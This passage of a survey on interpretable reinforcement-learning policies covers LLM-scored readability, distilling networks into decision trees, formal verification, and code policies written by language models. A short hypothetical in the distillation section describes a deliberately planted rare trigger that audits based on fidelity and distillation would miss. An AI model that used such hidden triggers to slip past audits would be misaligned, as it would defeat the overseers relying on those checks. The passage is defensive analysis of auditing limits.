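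These are opinions, mostly from people who already use behavior trees and may have been thinking of trees they built themselves. These opinions don't show that an outsider could predict what a tree will do.

The survey is more informative about the limits of readability. An engineer at the company found that even a short task with a few alternatives led to a "branching explosion" in the tree. More than 80% of the answers called it difficult to decide how much detail to put into a tree and how much to leave in the underlying code. One respondent wrote that fine detail "tends to fragment and obfuscate". Moving the detail into code creates a different problem for reviewers, as the Pac-Man example showed. Practitioners split evenly, 43% to 43%, on whether a very detailed tree is harder to modify.

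### Language models in place of readers

Tests with people take time and money. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, therefore proposed the LINT score, which uses three language models:

1. An explainer describes the program in everyday language, without going through it line by line.
2. A verifier rejects the description if it contains programming jargon.
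3. A reconstructor, which receives only the description and the rules of the programming language, tries to write the program again.

The score is the average similarity between the original programs π and their reconstructions π′:

LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′)

B compares behavior rather than text, for example by the share of game situations in which both programs choose the same action. The reconstructor makes five attempts per program, and only the best one counts.

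Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 in all three roles and tested 20 synthesized programs for the strategy game MicroRTS. The reconstructions chose the same action as the originals in 94% of situations, compared with 73% for a program picked at random from the same set. The researchers then added lines that didn't change what the programs did. Agreement fell to 87% with 10 extra lines and to 73% with 23, no better than the random pick. It fell less for scripts written by people, from 98% to 92% with 38 extra lines and to 85% with 71.

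This suggests that people should simplify an evolved tree before they or a language model try to explain it, because evolved policies often consist mostly of useless nodes.

A reconstruction can score well even if it reflects a misunderstanding of the original program. In one example, the original program put the command to train workers in an inner loop, which gave it priority over everything else. The reconstruction lost this priority but behaved the same, because at the start of the game the player has no barracks and lacks the resources to build one, so nothing competes with worker training for resources. On a map where the player starts with a barracks, the two programs might well behave differently.

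Bashir and colleagues caution that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than the program's intended readers, and that user studies should remain the gold standard. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably interpret a program correctly despite 23 useless lines, which would make the score less sensitive to the clutter that confuses people.

The programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) schedule jobs on factory machines by switching between five established rules, such as starting with the shortest operation. On a benchmark with 100 jobs and 20 machines, their schedules took 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for a neural network that chose between the same five rules. The researchers limited the programs' depth to four because large programs are hard for people to understand. They then used a language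 model, ChatGPT-4.1, to explain one of the programs rather than to score it.

That program has two conditions, each a weighted sum of five measures, so predicting a single choice can take ten multiplications. A language model can point out which measures matter most, but the names of the measures may mislead it. For instance, "machine load balance" is the gap between the highest and lowest machine loads, divided by the highest. It is zero when the loads are equal and rises as they diverge, so anyone who relies on the name would get its effect backwards.

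Hu and colleagues suggest checking that an explanation mentions only measures that appear in the program and gives the correct sign for each one's influence. This check wouldn't catch a misunderstood measure name. They leave testing these programs with people to later work, as does the DiPRL paper.

### Large policies and hidden faults

In all the prediction tests, people worked with small policies and predicted one decision at a time. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average after pruning, and the larger of the imitation trees that Marton and colleagues trained for comparison had nearly 300. Some researchers use size and running time as stand-ins for readability, but these measures can't show at what point people fail to understand such a tree as a whole.

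None of these studies asked readers to find a fault they didn't know about. The repair task in the Karel experiments came closest, but its participants knew the programs were imperfect.

Marton and colleagues describe finding a fault in a SYMPOL tree by reading it. They trained the tree in a grid world where the agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task consistently, but reading it showed that the agent had only learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty cell on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected. After they retrained it with random positions, it solved the new layouts too.

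This fault did not show in the training score, so the example shows why reading a policy can be worth the effort. But the researchers had an advantage in finding it, because they had built the method and the grid world exists to test for this kind of failure. They also report that neural policies failed in the same way, and a single trial with the goal moved would have exposed the problem in a network too.

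A fair test would put faults into some policies and leave others intact, then give them to reviewers who had no part in building them. One group would read trees, and another would get networks and a simulator for running any trials they chose. The researchers would give both groups equal time and count missed faults and false alarms. Hu and colleagues mention, in connection with DiPRL, that people may trust a policy too much because its code is easy to read, even if nobody has checked how it behaves. The researchers could help measure this danger by also asking the reviewers how confident they were.

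## Distilling trained networks into decision trees: what is kept, what can be proved, what faults appear

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error, as SYMPOL's unstable training showed. Distillation instead trains a neural network on the task first, then trains a simpler policy, the student, to imitate it, much as the NDPS racing programs imitated a neural driver. Imitation is easier because the network, the teacher, supplies an action for every state, and standard software can fit a tree to such examples in minutes.

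An overseer can replace the network with the distilled tree, or keep the network in control and read the tree to find out what the network does. A tree that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other.

### Labeling the states that the student visits

The simplest form of distillation is behavior cloning. A program records the teacher's action in every state during the task, and the student learns from these records. As with the racing programs, one mistake leads to more when the student acts on its own and drifts into states that the teacher never visited.

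*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a student's mistakes can compound. If a student errs with probability ε on the states its teacher visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and runs of 1,000 steps, that bound is 100 mistakes per run, because one run in ten could go wrong early and stay wrong until the end. If mistakes didn't affect later states, the average would be 0.1.

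Their students learned to play a version of *Super Mario Bros.* by imitating a planning program. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a cloned student never learned what to do right next to one, and Mario often got stuck there. More demonstrations didn't help, because the planner never got stuck.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

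1. The teacher performs the task, and a first student learns from the records.
2. The student performs the task. For every state it visits, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken there.
3. These labeled states join all the earlier ones, and a new student learns from the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps the student that does best in a final check.

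*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behavior cloning with an added loop for collecting data. In a kart-racing game, where a person supplied the labels, the student no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. Extra demonstration laps did not improve a student trained only by behavior cloning. A neural teacher suits DAgger even better than a person because fatigue doesn't limit how many states it can label.

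DAgger limits the student's extra loss to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate on states that the students themselves visit. The factor u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. It is small when the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when one wrong action can end the game. In that case, the guarantee is no better than the one for behavior cloning.

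### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore made the student concentrate on states where a mistake is expensive. Their method, VIPER, follows DAgger but resamples the collected states before it fits each tree. The probability of drawing a state *s* is proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

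V(s) is the expected total reward from following the teacher from state *s* onward. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action *a* and then follows the teacher. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state.

Suppose the data collected for CartPole contain two states:

| State | Share of the data | Value of the right push | Value of the wrong push | Weight | Share after resampling |
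|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole upright | 90% | 100 | 99 | 1 | 9% |
| Pole about to fall | 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 91% |

Now suppose the teacher pushes left in one state and right in the other, but the tree is too small to act differently in the two states. A tree fitted to the original data matches the teacher only when the pole is upright. Its fidelity, the share of decisions in which it agrees with the teacher, is 90%, and it loses an average of 0.1 × 90 = 9 points per decision. A tree fitted to the resampled data matches the teacher only when the pole is falling, so its fidelity is 10%, but it loses an average of 0.9 points per decision.

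Bastani and colleagues use a more extreme case to prove that ranking students by fidelity can put them in the wrong order. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. The teacher walks left and, one step before the end, takes a side exit worth 300 points. A student that always walks left makes 100 moves and agrees with the teacher on 99 of them, but misses the exit and earns nothing. A student that always walks right agrees with the teacher on one move in 100 and reaches the right-hand end, which is worth over 299 points.

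When there are more than two actions, the weight reflects the worst one, even if no student would ever choose it. Some networks provide only action probabilities, not estimates of future reward. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as Q, so a state gets a high weight when the network gives some action a very low probability. This is a good substitute only if the probabilities reflect what the actions are worth.

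### How much performance survives

In Atari Pong, where the maximum score is 21, VIPER needed much smaller trees than plain DAgger:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with three nodes earned the full score on a version of the pole-balancing task. For a simulated running robot, a tree scored 4,014, 4% below its teacher's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, far too many for a person to read.

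Later work casts some doubt on the weighting's advantage in size. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of a given size did about equally well on Atari Pong with and without the weighting. They suggest this may be because they used a different kind of tree or limited its size differently. Their formula also starts from the average value of the actions rather than the best one, which can change the weights when there are more than two actions. When Trivedi and colleagues tuned VIPER as a baseline for their Karel programs, the best settings left the weighting off in two of four tasks.

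The 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues is the largest comparison of students, with about 40,000 fitted. Roughly 35,000 were for simple control tasks such as CartPole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The teachers were ready-made networks from a public collection. The students were linear formulas, trees that test one input at a time, trees that can test combinations of inputs, and small neural networks.

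On the simple control tasks, students almost always matched their teachers. On the robot and Atari tasks, even the best distillation method produced students that fell short on average, though very small students that no developer would choose lower that average. Some fairly simple students solved Pong and a running-robot task, but no student solved the submarine game *Seaquest*, where the state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong. All the students were fairly small, so a tree with thousands of nodes might have done better, though it would be unreadable.

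Behavior cloning did worse than DAgger on the control and robot tasks, as the theory predicts. The version with VIPER's weighting did best on the Atari games, which is some evidence for the weighting after the negative result in 2024.

### Two measures of readability that can disagree

Kohler and colleagues rewrote each student policy in plain steps, then compared the policies' readability using the run time and size of the code. Without the rewriting, a large tree ran about as fast as a small one because the software's fixed overhead hid the difference.

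Like Lipton's two senses of simulatability, the two measures can rank models differently. For Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs and four actions, a full tree of depth seven is easier to follow for one decision than a network with two hidden layers of four units, but it is longer to write down. Each decision takes seven comparisons in the tree and 64 multiplications in the network. The tree contains 127 tests and 128 leaves, while the network has only 76 parameters.

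The family of students with the best trade-off between performance and readability depended on the task. A tree did best in Pong and a small network did best in Lunar Lander, whichever measure the researchers used. The Lunar Lander result fits the poor scores of other single-input trees on that task. In Pong, students succeeded only if they were simple enough. Kohler and colleagues compare this with regularization, which means restricting a model so that it generalizes better.

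The evidence offered for the two measures is that their results agree with earlier user studies, which found, for instance, that people find larger trees harder to understand. Still, 76 unexplained numbers may take much longer to understand than 127 tests of familiar quantities.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved about their Pong players

VIPER's main purpose was to produce policies that software could verify. Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses, though they proved this for a toy version of Pong rather than the Atari game. In the toy version, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player only has to keep the ball from getting past the paddle.

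The proof works because everything in this game is piecewise linear. The ball travels in straight lines and bounces without losing speed. The tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each, and within a region, linear formulas give the next state. The question of whether the ball can ever get past the paddle then becomes a large set of linear inequalities, and the program Z3 can determine whether any state satisfies them.

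Bastani and colleagues assumed that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a minimum vertical speed, and set out to prove that it always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from that point, so the proof covers games of any length.

The tree had 31 nodes and had earned the full 250 points in all 50 test games, but Z3 found a case in which it can lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. After examining this case, the researchers found two possible repairs, which were to add a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region or to make the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the player never loses, and each check took under five seconds.

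For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the game behaves, so they couldn't prove that the 769-node tree wins or even that it never misses a ball. They computed only its local robustness at five random states, which is how far the inputs can move from each state before the tree chooses a different action. Each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. For a neural network, the verification program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. These timings are from 2018, so they are a poor guide to current tools.

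For pole balancing, Z3 proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step run, using a linear approximation of the physics. On a related task, a tree and its teacher both had perfect scores, which only required that the pole not fall. Neither was stable, meaning that neither reliably brought the cart and pole to rest at the target. Getting a tree that was provably stable near the target required distilling a different teacher, a classical controller with its own stability guarantee.

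### How hard it is to verify trees and networks

Proving what a policy does in one state or region of states requires only the policy, but proving what happens over time also requires a model of the world it acts in. *VESPA* (2026) combines the policy and the model for trees that test one input at a time. The tests in such a tree divide the state space into boxes, each with one action. VESPA starts with a set of possible states, splits it along the tree's boundaries, calculates where each piece can go after its action, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. Checking whether a box touches an unsafe region takes a short, constant time. However, the number of boxes can grow with each step, and the proof covers only the steps calculated.

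Theory supports the view that trees are easier to check than networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that, under standard assumptions, the questions it studies about a model's decisions are easier for a computer to answer for a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees than for networks with hidden layers. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) covers one such question, which is how many inputs could change at most without changing the decision. When the patrol robot's battery is low, for instance, it charges whether or not there is an obstacle, so one input can change. An algorithm can answer this question for decision diagrams in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem, but no such algorithm exists for networks with hidden layers if the standard assumptions hold.

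These results are about worst cases, and a particular small network may be easy to check. They also don't guarantee that the answer will be useful to an auditor, who normally cares only about inputs that can occur. According to *Hard to Explain* (2024), if a neural network decides which inputs count as realistic, explaining even a simple model becomes about as hard as explaining that network. A readable tree can therefore lose its advantage if the system around it is neural.

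Kohler and colleagues measured how long it took to verify their student networks, using 500 random queries per task. Each query tested whether any state in a given region leads to an action in a given range. In Lunar Lander, a useful query would be whether the policy ever pushes the craft downward when it is close to the ground. They reported only the cases where the answer was no, because in those the software has proved that no such state exists. Verification time rose exponentially as networks became larger or slower to run.

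They didn't time verification of the trees, because trees require different verification software, and they criticize Bastani and colleagues for comparing times across two programs. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure readability. But an auditor who only needs a proof cares how long it takes with the best tool available for each kind of policy.

### The Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

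The best-known fault that researchers found by reading a distilled tree is also in Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that work with named objects instead of pixels. Software lists the objects on the screen, such as the ball and the two paddles, with their positions. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and VIPER distills it into a tree.

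The agents were about as strong as ordinary networks that learn from pixels. In Pong, they scored 17.2 on average, compared with 16.4 for the pixel networks. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed a decision through the tree, they saw that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. The researchers measured a 99.6% correlation between their vertical positions, so an agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is nearly always in line with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

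Testing the trained agents in a version of the game where the opponent still plays but is invisible confirmed the fault. Their scores fell to the level of random play. The pixel networks collapsed too, so distillation did not cause the fault. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed it. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player, but they don't show how the network uses what they highlight.

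Removing the opponent from the agent's list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the fault. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible, and it averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game, so the repair did not reduce its performance there.

The Pong example is stronger than the grid-world fault that Marton and colleagues found in a SYMPOL tree, because few people would think of hiding the opponent in Pong, whereas moving the goal is an obvious test. Reading the tree showed the researchers which test to run, and that test exposed the same weakness in networks that nobody could read. However, the researchers knew the game and had chosen the objects and relations themselves.

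The object lists were also unusually accurate, because the software read them from the game's memory instead of recognizing objects in the image. When the researchers simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, object-based networks still learned about as well in every game except *Kangaroo*. Removing the relations made the trees worse in six of nine games and the networks worse in only one. A tree that tests one input at a time needs many tests just to approximate a distance that a network can compute from two positions.

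Delfosse and colleagues found other agents that earned points without doing what the game's designers intended. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which earned more points. An extra reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo corrected this. In a skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for being close to the flags it was supposed to pass between, and it learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed.

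### Repairs made in the code

SCoBots had to be retrained after each repair. INTERPRETER, introduced by Kohler and colleagues in 2024, turns a distilled tree into a short Python program that people can edit directly. Its conditions test either one input or the difference between two, such as the player's height minus the ball's. These differences were essential on Atari games, where trees without them never came close to their teachers' performance.

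With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. They also matched them on two simulated robots but failed to control two others, a walking robot and a hopping one. Kohler and colleagues then made three changes by hand:

- **Seaquest.** The player's submarine is supposed to pick up divers and bring them to the surface, but the game gives more immediate rewards for shooting enemies. The researchers added one rule at the top of the program that makes the submarine rise when it has a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.
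- **Pong.** One of the program's six conditions tested the height of the opponent's paddle. The researchers replaced this with the height of the ball. The program played as well as before and no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving after each return.
- **Tennis.** No single program matched the teacher. The researchers distilled one program for each side of the court and wrote a line that selects between them. Together, the two programs of 32 nodes did better than one program of 64.

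The first two edits took a line or less and no retraining, which is probably the clearest practical benefit of distillation in these studies. They also required knowledge that isn't in the code. The condition in the *Seaquest* rule is `diver_0.x > 0`, which doesn't show whether `diver_0` is in the water or already on board. The new rule also takes priority over every other rule, including those for avoiding sharks. A reader would have to run the program to find out how many submarines the agent loses as a result.

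Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods, and INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings for how easy it was to interpret, trust and adjust. The study did not check whether participants understood the programs correctly. The car experiment by Tambwekar and colleagues showed that people don't always prefer the format that helps them predict a policy's behavior.

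### Whether the tree replaces the network or explains it

If the student replaces the teacher, an auditor reads and verifies the policy that will run. The developer can see any loss of performance in advance and decide whether to accept it. The loss was 4% for the running robot. For the walking and hopping robots, none of INTERPRETER's programs was good enough to replace the teacher. Replacement can also introduce faults that the teacher didn't have. In toy Pong, the tree missed the ball in a case where the teacher did not, although Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether the teacher would miss in other cases.

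If the network stays in control and the student only explains it, proofs about the student don't apply to the network. The repaired toy Pong tree never loses, but its teacher might, because it may choose a different action in some state that nobody has tried.

The Atari Pong tree that VIPER produced in 2018 shows how a distilled tree could misrepresent its teacher. The tree's inputs described the ball and the player's own paddle but not the opponent's. Its teacher was a network that saw the whole screen, and Delfosse and colleagues later found that networks of the same type failed when the opponent was invisible. If VIPER's teacher had this fault, the tree couldn't have revealed it. Because the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, the tree would have expressed the teacher's choices in terms of the ball and still earned a perfect score. It would be a better policy than its teacher,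 but an auditor who used it to explain the teacher would miss the teacher's reliance on the opponent's paddle.

A distilled program can match the original policy's decisions perfectly and still follow a different rule. In a crop simulator, INTERPRETER distilled a human expert's fertilizer rule into a program that agreed with it in 100% of decisions. The expert's rule applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing, but the program tests quantities such as the nitrogen reading minus the number of days since planting. The two agree as long as nitrogen follows its usual course, but an unusual reading might make the program fertilize on a different day. The program is also harder to understand than the expert's rule.

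Rare behavior is the hardest to catch. Suppose a network drives a warehouse robot safely except when a certain reflective sign comes into view, which happens in one state out of 10,000. An auditor distills the network into a tree and compares the two on 100,000 states. The tree knows nothing about the sign and disagrees with the network in 1,000 states:

| | States | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
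| Sign in view | 10 | 10 |
| No sign in view | 99,990 | 990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The tree's fidelity is 99%. Most of the disagreements are harmless, such as starting a turn slightly early, so the ten dangerous ones are easy to overlook. If the tree had learned the dangerous behavior perfectly, its fidelity would have been 99.01%, so fidelity barely differs between a tree that reproduces the fault and one that misses it.

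The sign may also be missing from the training data. With 10,000 training states, the chance of this is 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If someone planted the behavior deliberately and the sign never appears in training or testing, the chance is 100%. Better distillation doesn't help much. DAgger adds the states that the student visits, but nothing directs the student toward the sign. VIPER can give a state more weight only after it has been collected, and it relies on the teacher being audited to estimate how bad a mistake would be.

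An auditor could run the tree alongside the network and raise an alarm whenever they disagree. That would catch the robot when it sees the sign. But at 99% fidelity, a run of 1,000 steps would set off about ten alarms, nearly all of them false, and operators would soon ignore them.

Proofs about a tree also hold for the network if the two are exactly equivalent. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts neural controllers into such trees and then verifies them together with the system they control. The conversion works because many networks use units that either pass on their summed input (are "on") or output zero. For any given set of "on" units, the network's output is a linear formula of its inputs, so a tree can test which units are on and keep one formula in each leaf. The patrol robot's small network has 32 hidden units,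 which allows up to 4.3 billion on-off patterns, although most of them may never occur. An exact tree can therefore be useful for proofs but too large for a person to read.

The 2023 study also describes two ways to check behavior over time. The software can examine a whole run at once or calculate the reachable states a few steps at a time. The second is often more manageable, but small overestimates add up, so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

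### Rudin's case for readable models, and the case for reading the network

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of using readable models from the start when the stakes are high. Her central argument is that an explanation that sometimes disagrees with the network is wrong about it in those cases, and people who rely on the explanation may not know which cases those are. If the explanation always agreed with the network, it could replace it. She also rejects the common assumption that a readable model has to perform worse.

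The experiments with distilled trees support the first part of her case well, but the second part depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, which showed that a small tree can always act optimally in a class of continuous mazes if its tests may combine several inputs, but they object that a policy isn't readable just because it is a tree. Their own distilled trees matched the teachers on simple control tasks but not in *Seaquest*, and INTERPRETER failed on two of the four robots tested. Better methods may close some of these gaps, as DiPRL did in Lunar Lander. For now, a developer who insists on a small readable policy has to give up performance on some tasks.

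Others keep the network and try to make its parts understandable. This lets them study the policy that actually runs, and the approach can work when the input is a camera image, with no list of objects for a tree to test. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, recorded the output of individual neurons in compact networks while the networks controlled a pendulum, a running robot and a simulated car. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's output from the physical state. Each path through the tree describes a situation in which the neuron responds in a certain way.

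In the running robot, one neuron followed the phases of the robot's stride. Another became most active when a foot touched down too early or the robot was about to flip forward, so engineers could monitor it for warning of a fall. Wang and colleagues also measured how "disentangled" each network was, or how far each neuron specialized in one kind of situation. The type of network that did best overall had about four paths per neuron on the running task, each with about two conditions. They judged readability by the size of these descriptions, which earlier research had linked to people's response times and satisfaction. They did not test the descriptions on readers.

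This approach has some of the weaknesses of distillation, because each small tree is trained to imitate a single neuron. The tree learns only from states in the recordings, so it too would miss the reflective sign. People also choose which physical quantities the tree may test, such as the simulated car's heading and its distance from the center of the lane. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such quantities may not capture everything the network has learned, and that their trees describe single moments rather than sequences of actions.

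The importance maps in Pong are a further warning, since they also came from the network that was playing. The researchers exposed the fault by changing one thing in the game and watching the trained agents' scores. A neuron that seems to respond to early touchdowns needs the same kind of experiment, in which researchers make the robot trip on purpose and check whether the neuron reacts every time.

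## Policies written as code by language models, and whether such models can themselves be distilled

A developer can have a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code) write a policy as a program instead of distilling it from a trained network. The model's first attempt is often poor, so researchers build a search around it. One such search, FunSearch, produced the shortest-path program for the sparse maze. Language models also act as agents, for example by managing someone's phone or calendar, and some researchers are now trying to turn those agents into fixed programs too.

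### How the search works

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, use a typical loop:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and writes several policies as short Python functions.
2. A simulator runs each policy for a number of episodes and calculates its average reward. A program that crashes or picks an invalid action gets the lowest score.
3. The search selects some of the better programs.
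4. The model receives their code and scores, often with notes on how they failed, and writes new versions.
5. The best old and new programs form the next generation, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does this on a larger scale. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), it keeps its programs in several separate populations, picks a promising parent program, has a model edit the code, and tests the result in a sandbox.

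The loop is the same as in genetic programming, except that a language model writes the new candidates. Suppose the patrol robot's program has no charging rule. Genetic programming can add one only if a random change puts *Battery low?* and *Charge* in the right place. A language model that receives the program and a log entry such as "battery empty while patrolling" can add the rule on its first attempt.

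| | Genetic programming | Search with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| New candidates | Random changes and exchanges of branches | Edits by a model that receives code, scores and logs |
| Prior knowledge | Conditions, actions and grammar from the designer | The task description, plus whatever the model learned from text and code |
| Main costs | Simulation | Simulation and model calls |

The model's prior knowledge speeds up the search but, as in the sparse maze, makes success on a familiar problem harder to interpret.

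The feedback given to the model also matters a good deal. Guo and colleagues compared three versions of the loop on Lunar Lander, each using about 45 model calls. Two versions gave the model little more than earlier programs and their scores, and reached average rewards of 9.1 and 6.2. The third added episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, and reached 66.6. Some of that gain probably came from the knowledge people put into the hints.

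### A lunar lander in 59 lines

Guo and colleagues then extended the third version to about 200 model calls. The best program has 59 lines. In outline, it uses the first rule that applies at the craft's current height:

```
high up:        falling faster than 1.0       -> main engine
                tilted or rotating            -> side engine
medium height:  falling faster than 0.5       -> main engine
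                off to one side and drifting  -> side engine
                tilted                        -> side engine
low down:       falling faster than 0.2       -> main engine
                off to one side               -> side engine
no rule applies:                                 do nothing
```

The program scored 143.6 on average, compared with 214 for a neural policy that trained for about the same number of simulated steps. But 70% of the program's episodes counted as successful, compared with 60% of the network's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the code is more reliable where safety matters.

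Their own numbers point the other way. An episode counts as a success if its reward is at least 200. If successful episodes averaged 250 for both policies, the program's other episodes averaged

(143.6 − 0.7 × 250) / 0.3 ≈ −105

and the network's averaged (214 − 0.6 × 250) / 0.4 = 160. A crash costs 100 points, so the program's failures were probably mostly crashes, while many of the network's could have been safe landings that used too much fuel or missed the pad. The 70% is also a thin lead. The search scored each program on ten episodes, and over ten episodes the difference is a single landing. DiPRL's programs did better than both, though with different training settings.

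Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also gave the model pictures of what each policy had done, such as the path of a flight. They made 2,000 model queries per run and trained the neural policies on the same number of episodes. In new Lunar Lander episodes, the programs scored 0.819 and the best network 0.846, on a scale where anything above 1 means every landing succeeded. On new tracks in a car-racing task, the programs scored 96.4 out of 100 and the network 94.5. Without pictures, the same search scored 0.776 on Lunar Lander and 79.3 on car racing, so the pictures helped more in car racing, the harder task.

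The search that produced these programs began with working policies. When Hu, Tong and colleagues removed those policies, GPT-4o-mini's training score in Lunar Lander fell from 1.090 to 0.667, but the newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.013 without them.

### Programs against models that choose every move

A language model can also play a game directly, by reading the situation and naming an action at every step. Three studies compared this with code that a model had written in advance. *Code to Control* used six Atari games. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used 16 one-player text games, such as Sudoku-style puzzles and Blackjack. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 bots, most of them from old programming competitions.

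| Task | Code policy | Model choosing each move | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, best episode | 18 | −17 | Above 18 |
| Text games, average reward | 0.870 | 0.844 | – |
| Rock-paper-scissors, average result minus worst loss | 122.1 | 126.0 | −532.1 |

The code policies roughly matched or outperformed the models that chose every move, and they were far cheaper to run. In the text games, a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the programs over an average of 89 rounds of search. The finished programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 at two levels of reasoning effort cost about $640. However, the programs' overall lead over the stronger GPT-5.2 setting came from a few games, as they won three, lost five and tied eight. In Atari, a program picked an action in 11 millionths of a second, while the language model took 1.29 seconds, which is far too long for a fast game.

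The comparisons with networks are less clear. In Atari, code policies beat a neural policy trained for 20 million steps in three games and lost to it in three, including Pong, though they needed fewer than 60,000 steps in most games. In rock-paper-scissors, the network is a very weak baseline because it lost heavily, while random play would break even on average.

*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) reports that neural policies beat programs on average in a set of small games, mostly because of their results in two games. In one, the network learned to circle a button and press it rapidly. The program search found the same trick, but the language used for the programs didn't allow such frequent presses. The networks failed where rewards were rare, as in a dodgeball game, because an agent that starts with random actions hardly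 ever scores. The programs' language had terms for the ball and the target, so the search tried policies that used both.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, tested cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote and revised policies for *Overcooked V2*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The models could test each program only with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues then paired programs from separate runs. In six kitchens, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 130 to 218 points, depending on the kitchen, while the best published neural method for each averaged 6 to 112. The neural networks often scored well with copies of themselves, but separately trained networks had settled on different habits, such as who fetches what.

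Chirra and colleagues found that programs cooperated well even when different models wrote them, although shared habits may help programs by the same model fit together. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain this cooperation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. In the card game *Hanabi*, however, the programs scored below the strongest neural methods. The best results in play with bots trained on human games came from a hybrid in which a program guided the training of a neural network, so the final policy is no longer readable.

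### Hard tasks and long programs

A 59-line lander program is easy to read, but programs for harder tasks are much longer. In *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), coding agents revised policies for 16 simulated tasks, with 128 practice episodes for each. GPT-5.5's selected programs averaged about 9 functions and 9 branches for simple control tasks, and about 30 functions and 68 branches for tasks that required image recognition or planning. If each of the 68 branches could go either way independently, there would be about 3 × 10²⁰ paths through the code. Many are impossible in practice, but nobody could check the rest one by one.

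On the harder tasks, the two agents that wrote the most elaborate programs came close to the best scores, while the two with simpler programs did little better than random play. Limiting the length of the programs would make these policies easier to audit but might remove code they need to perform well.

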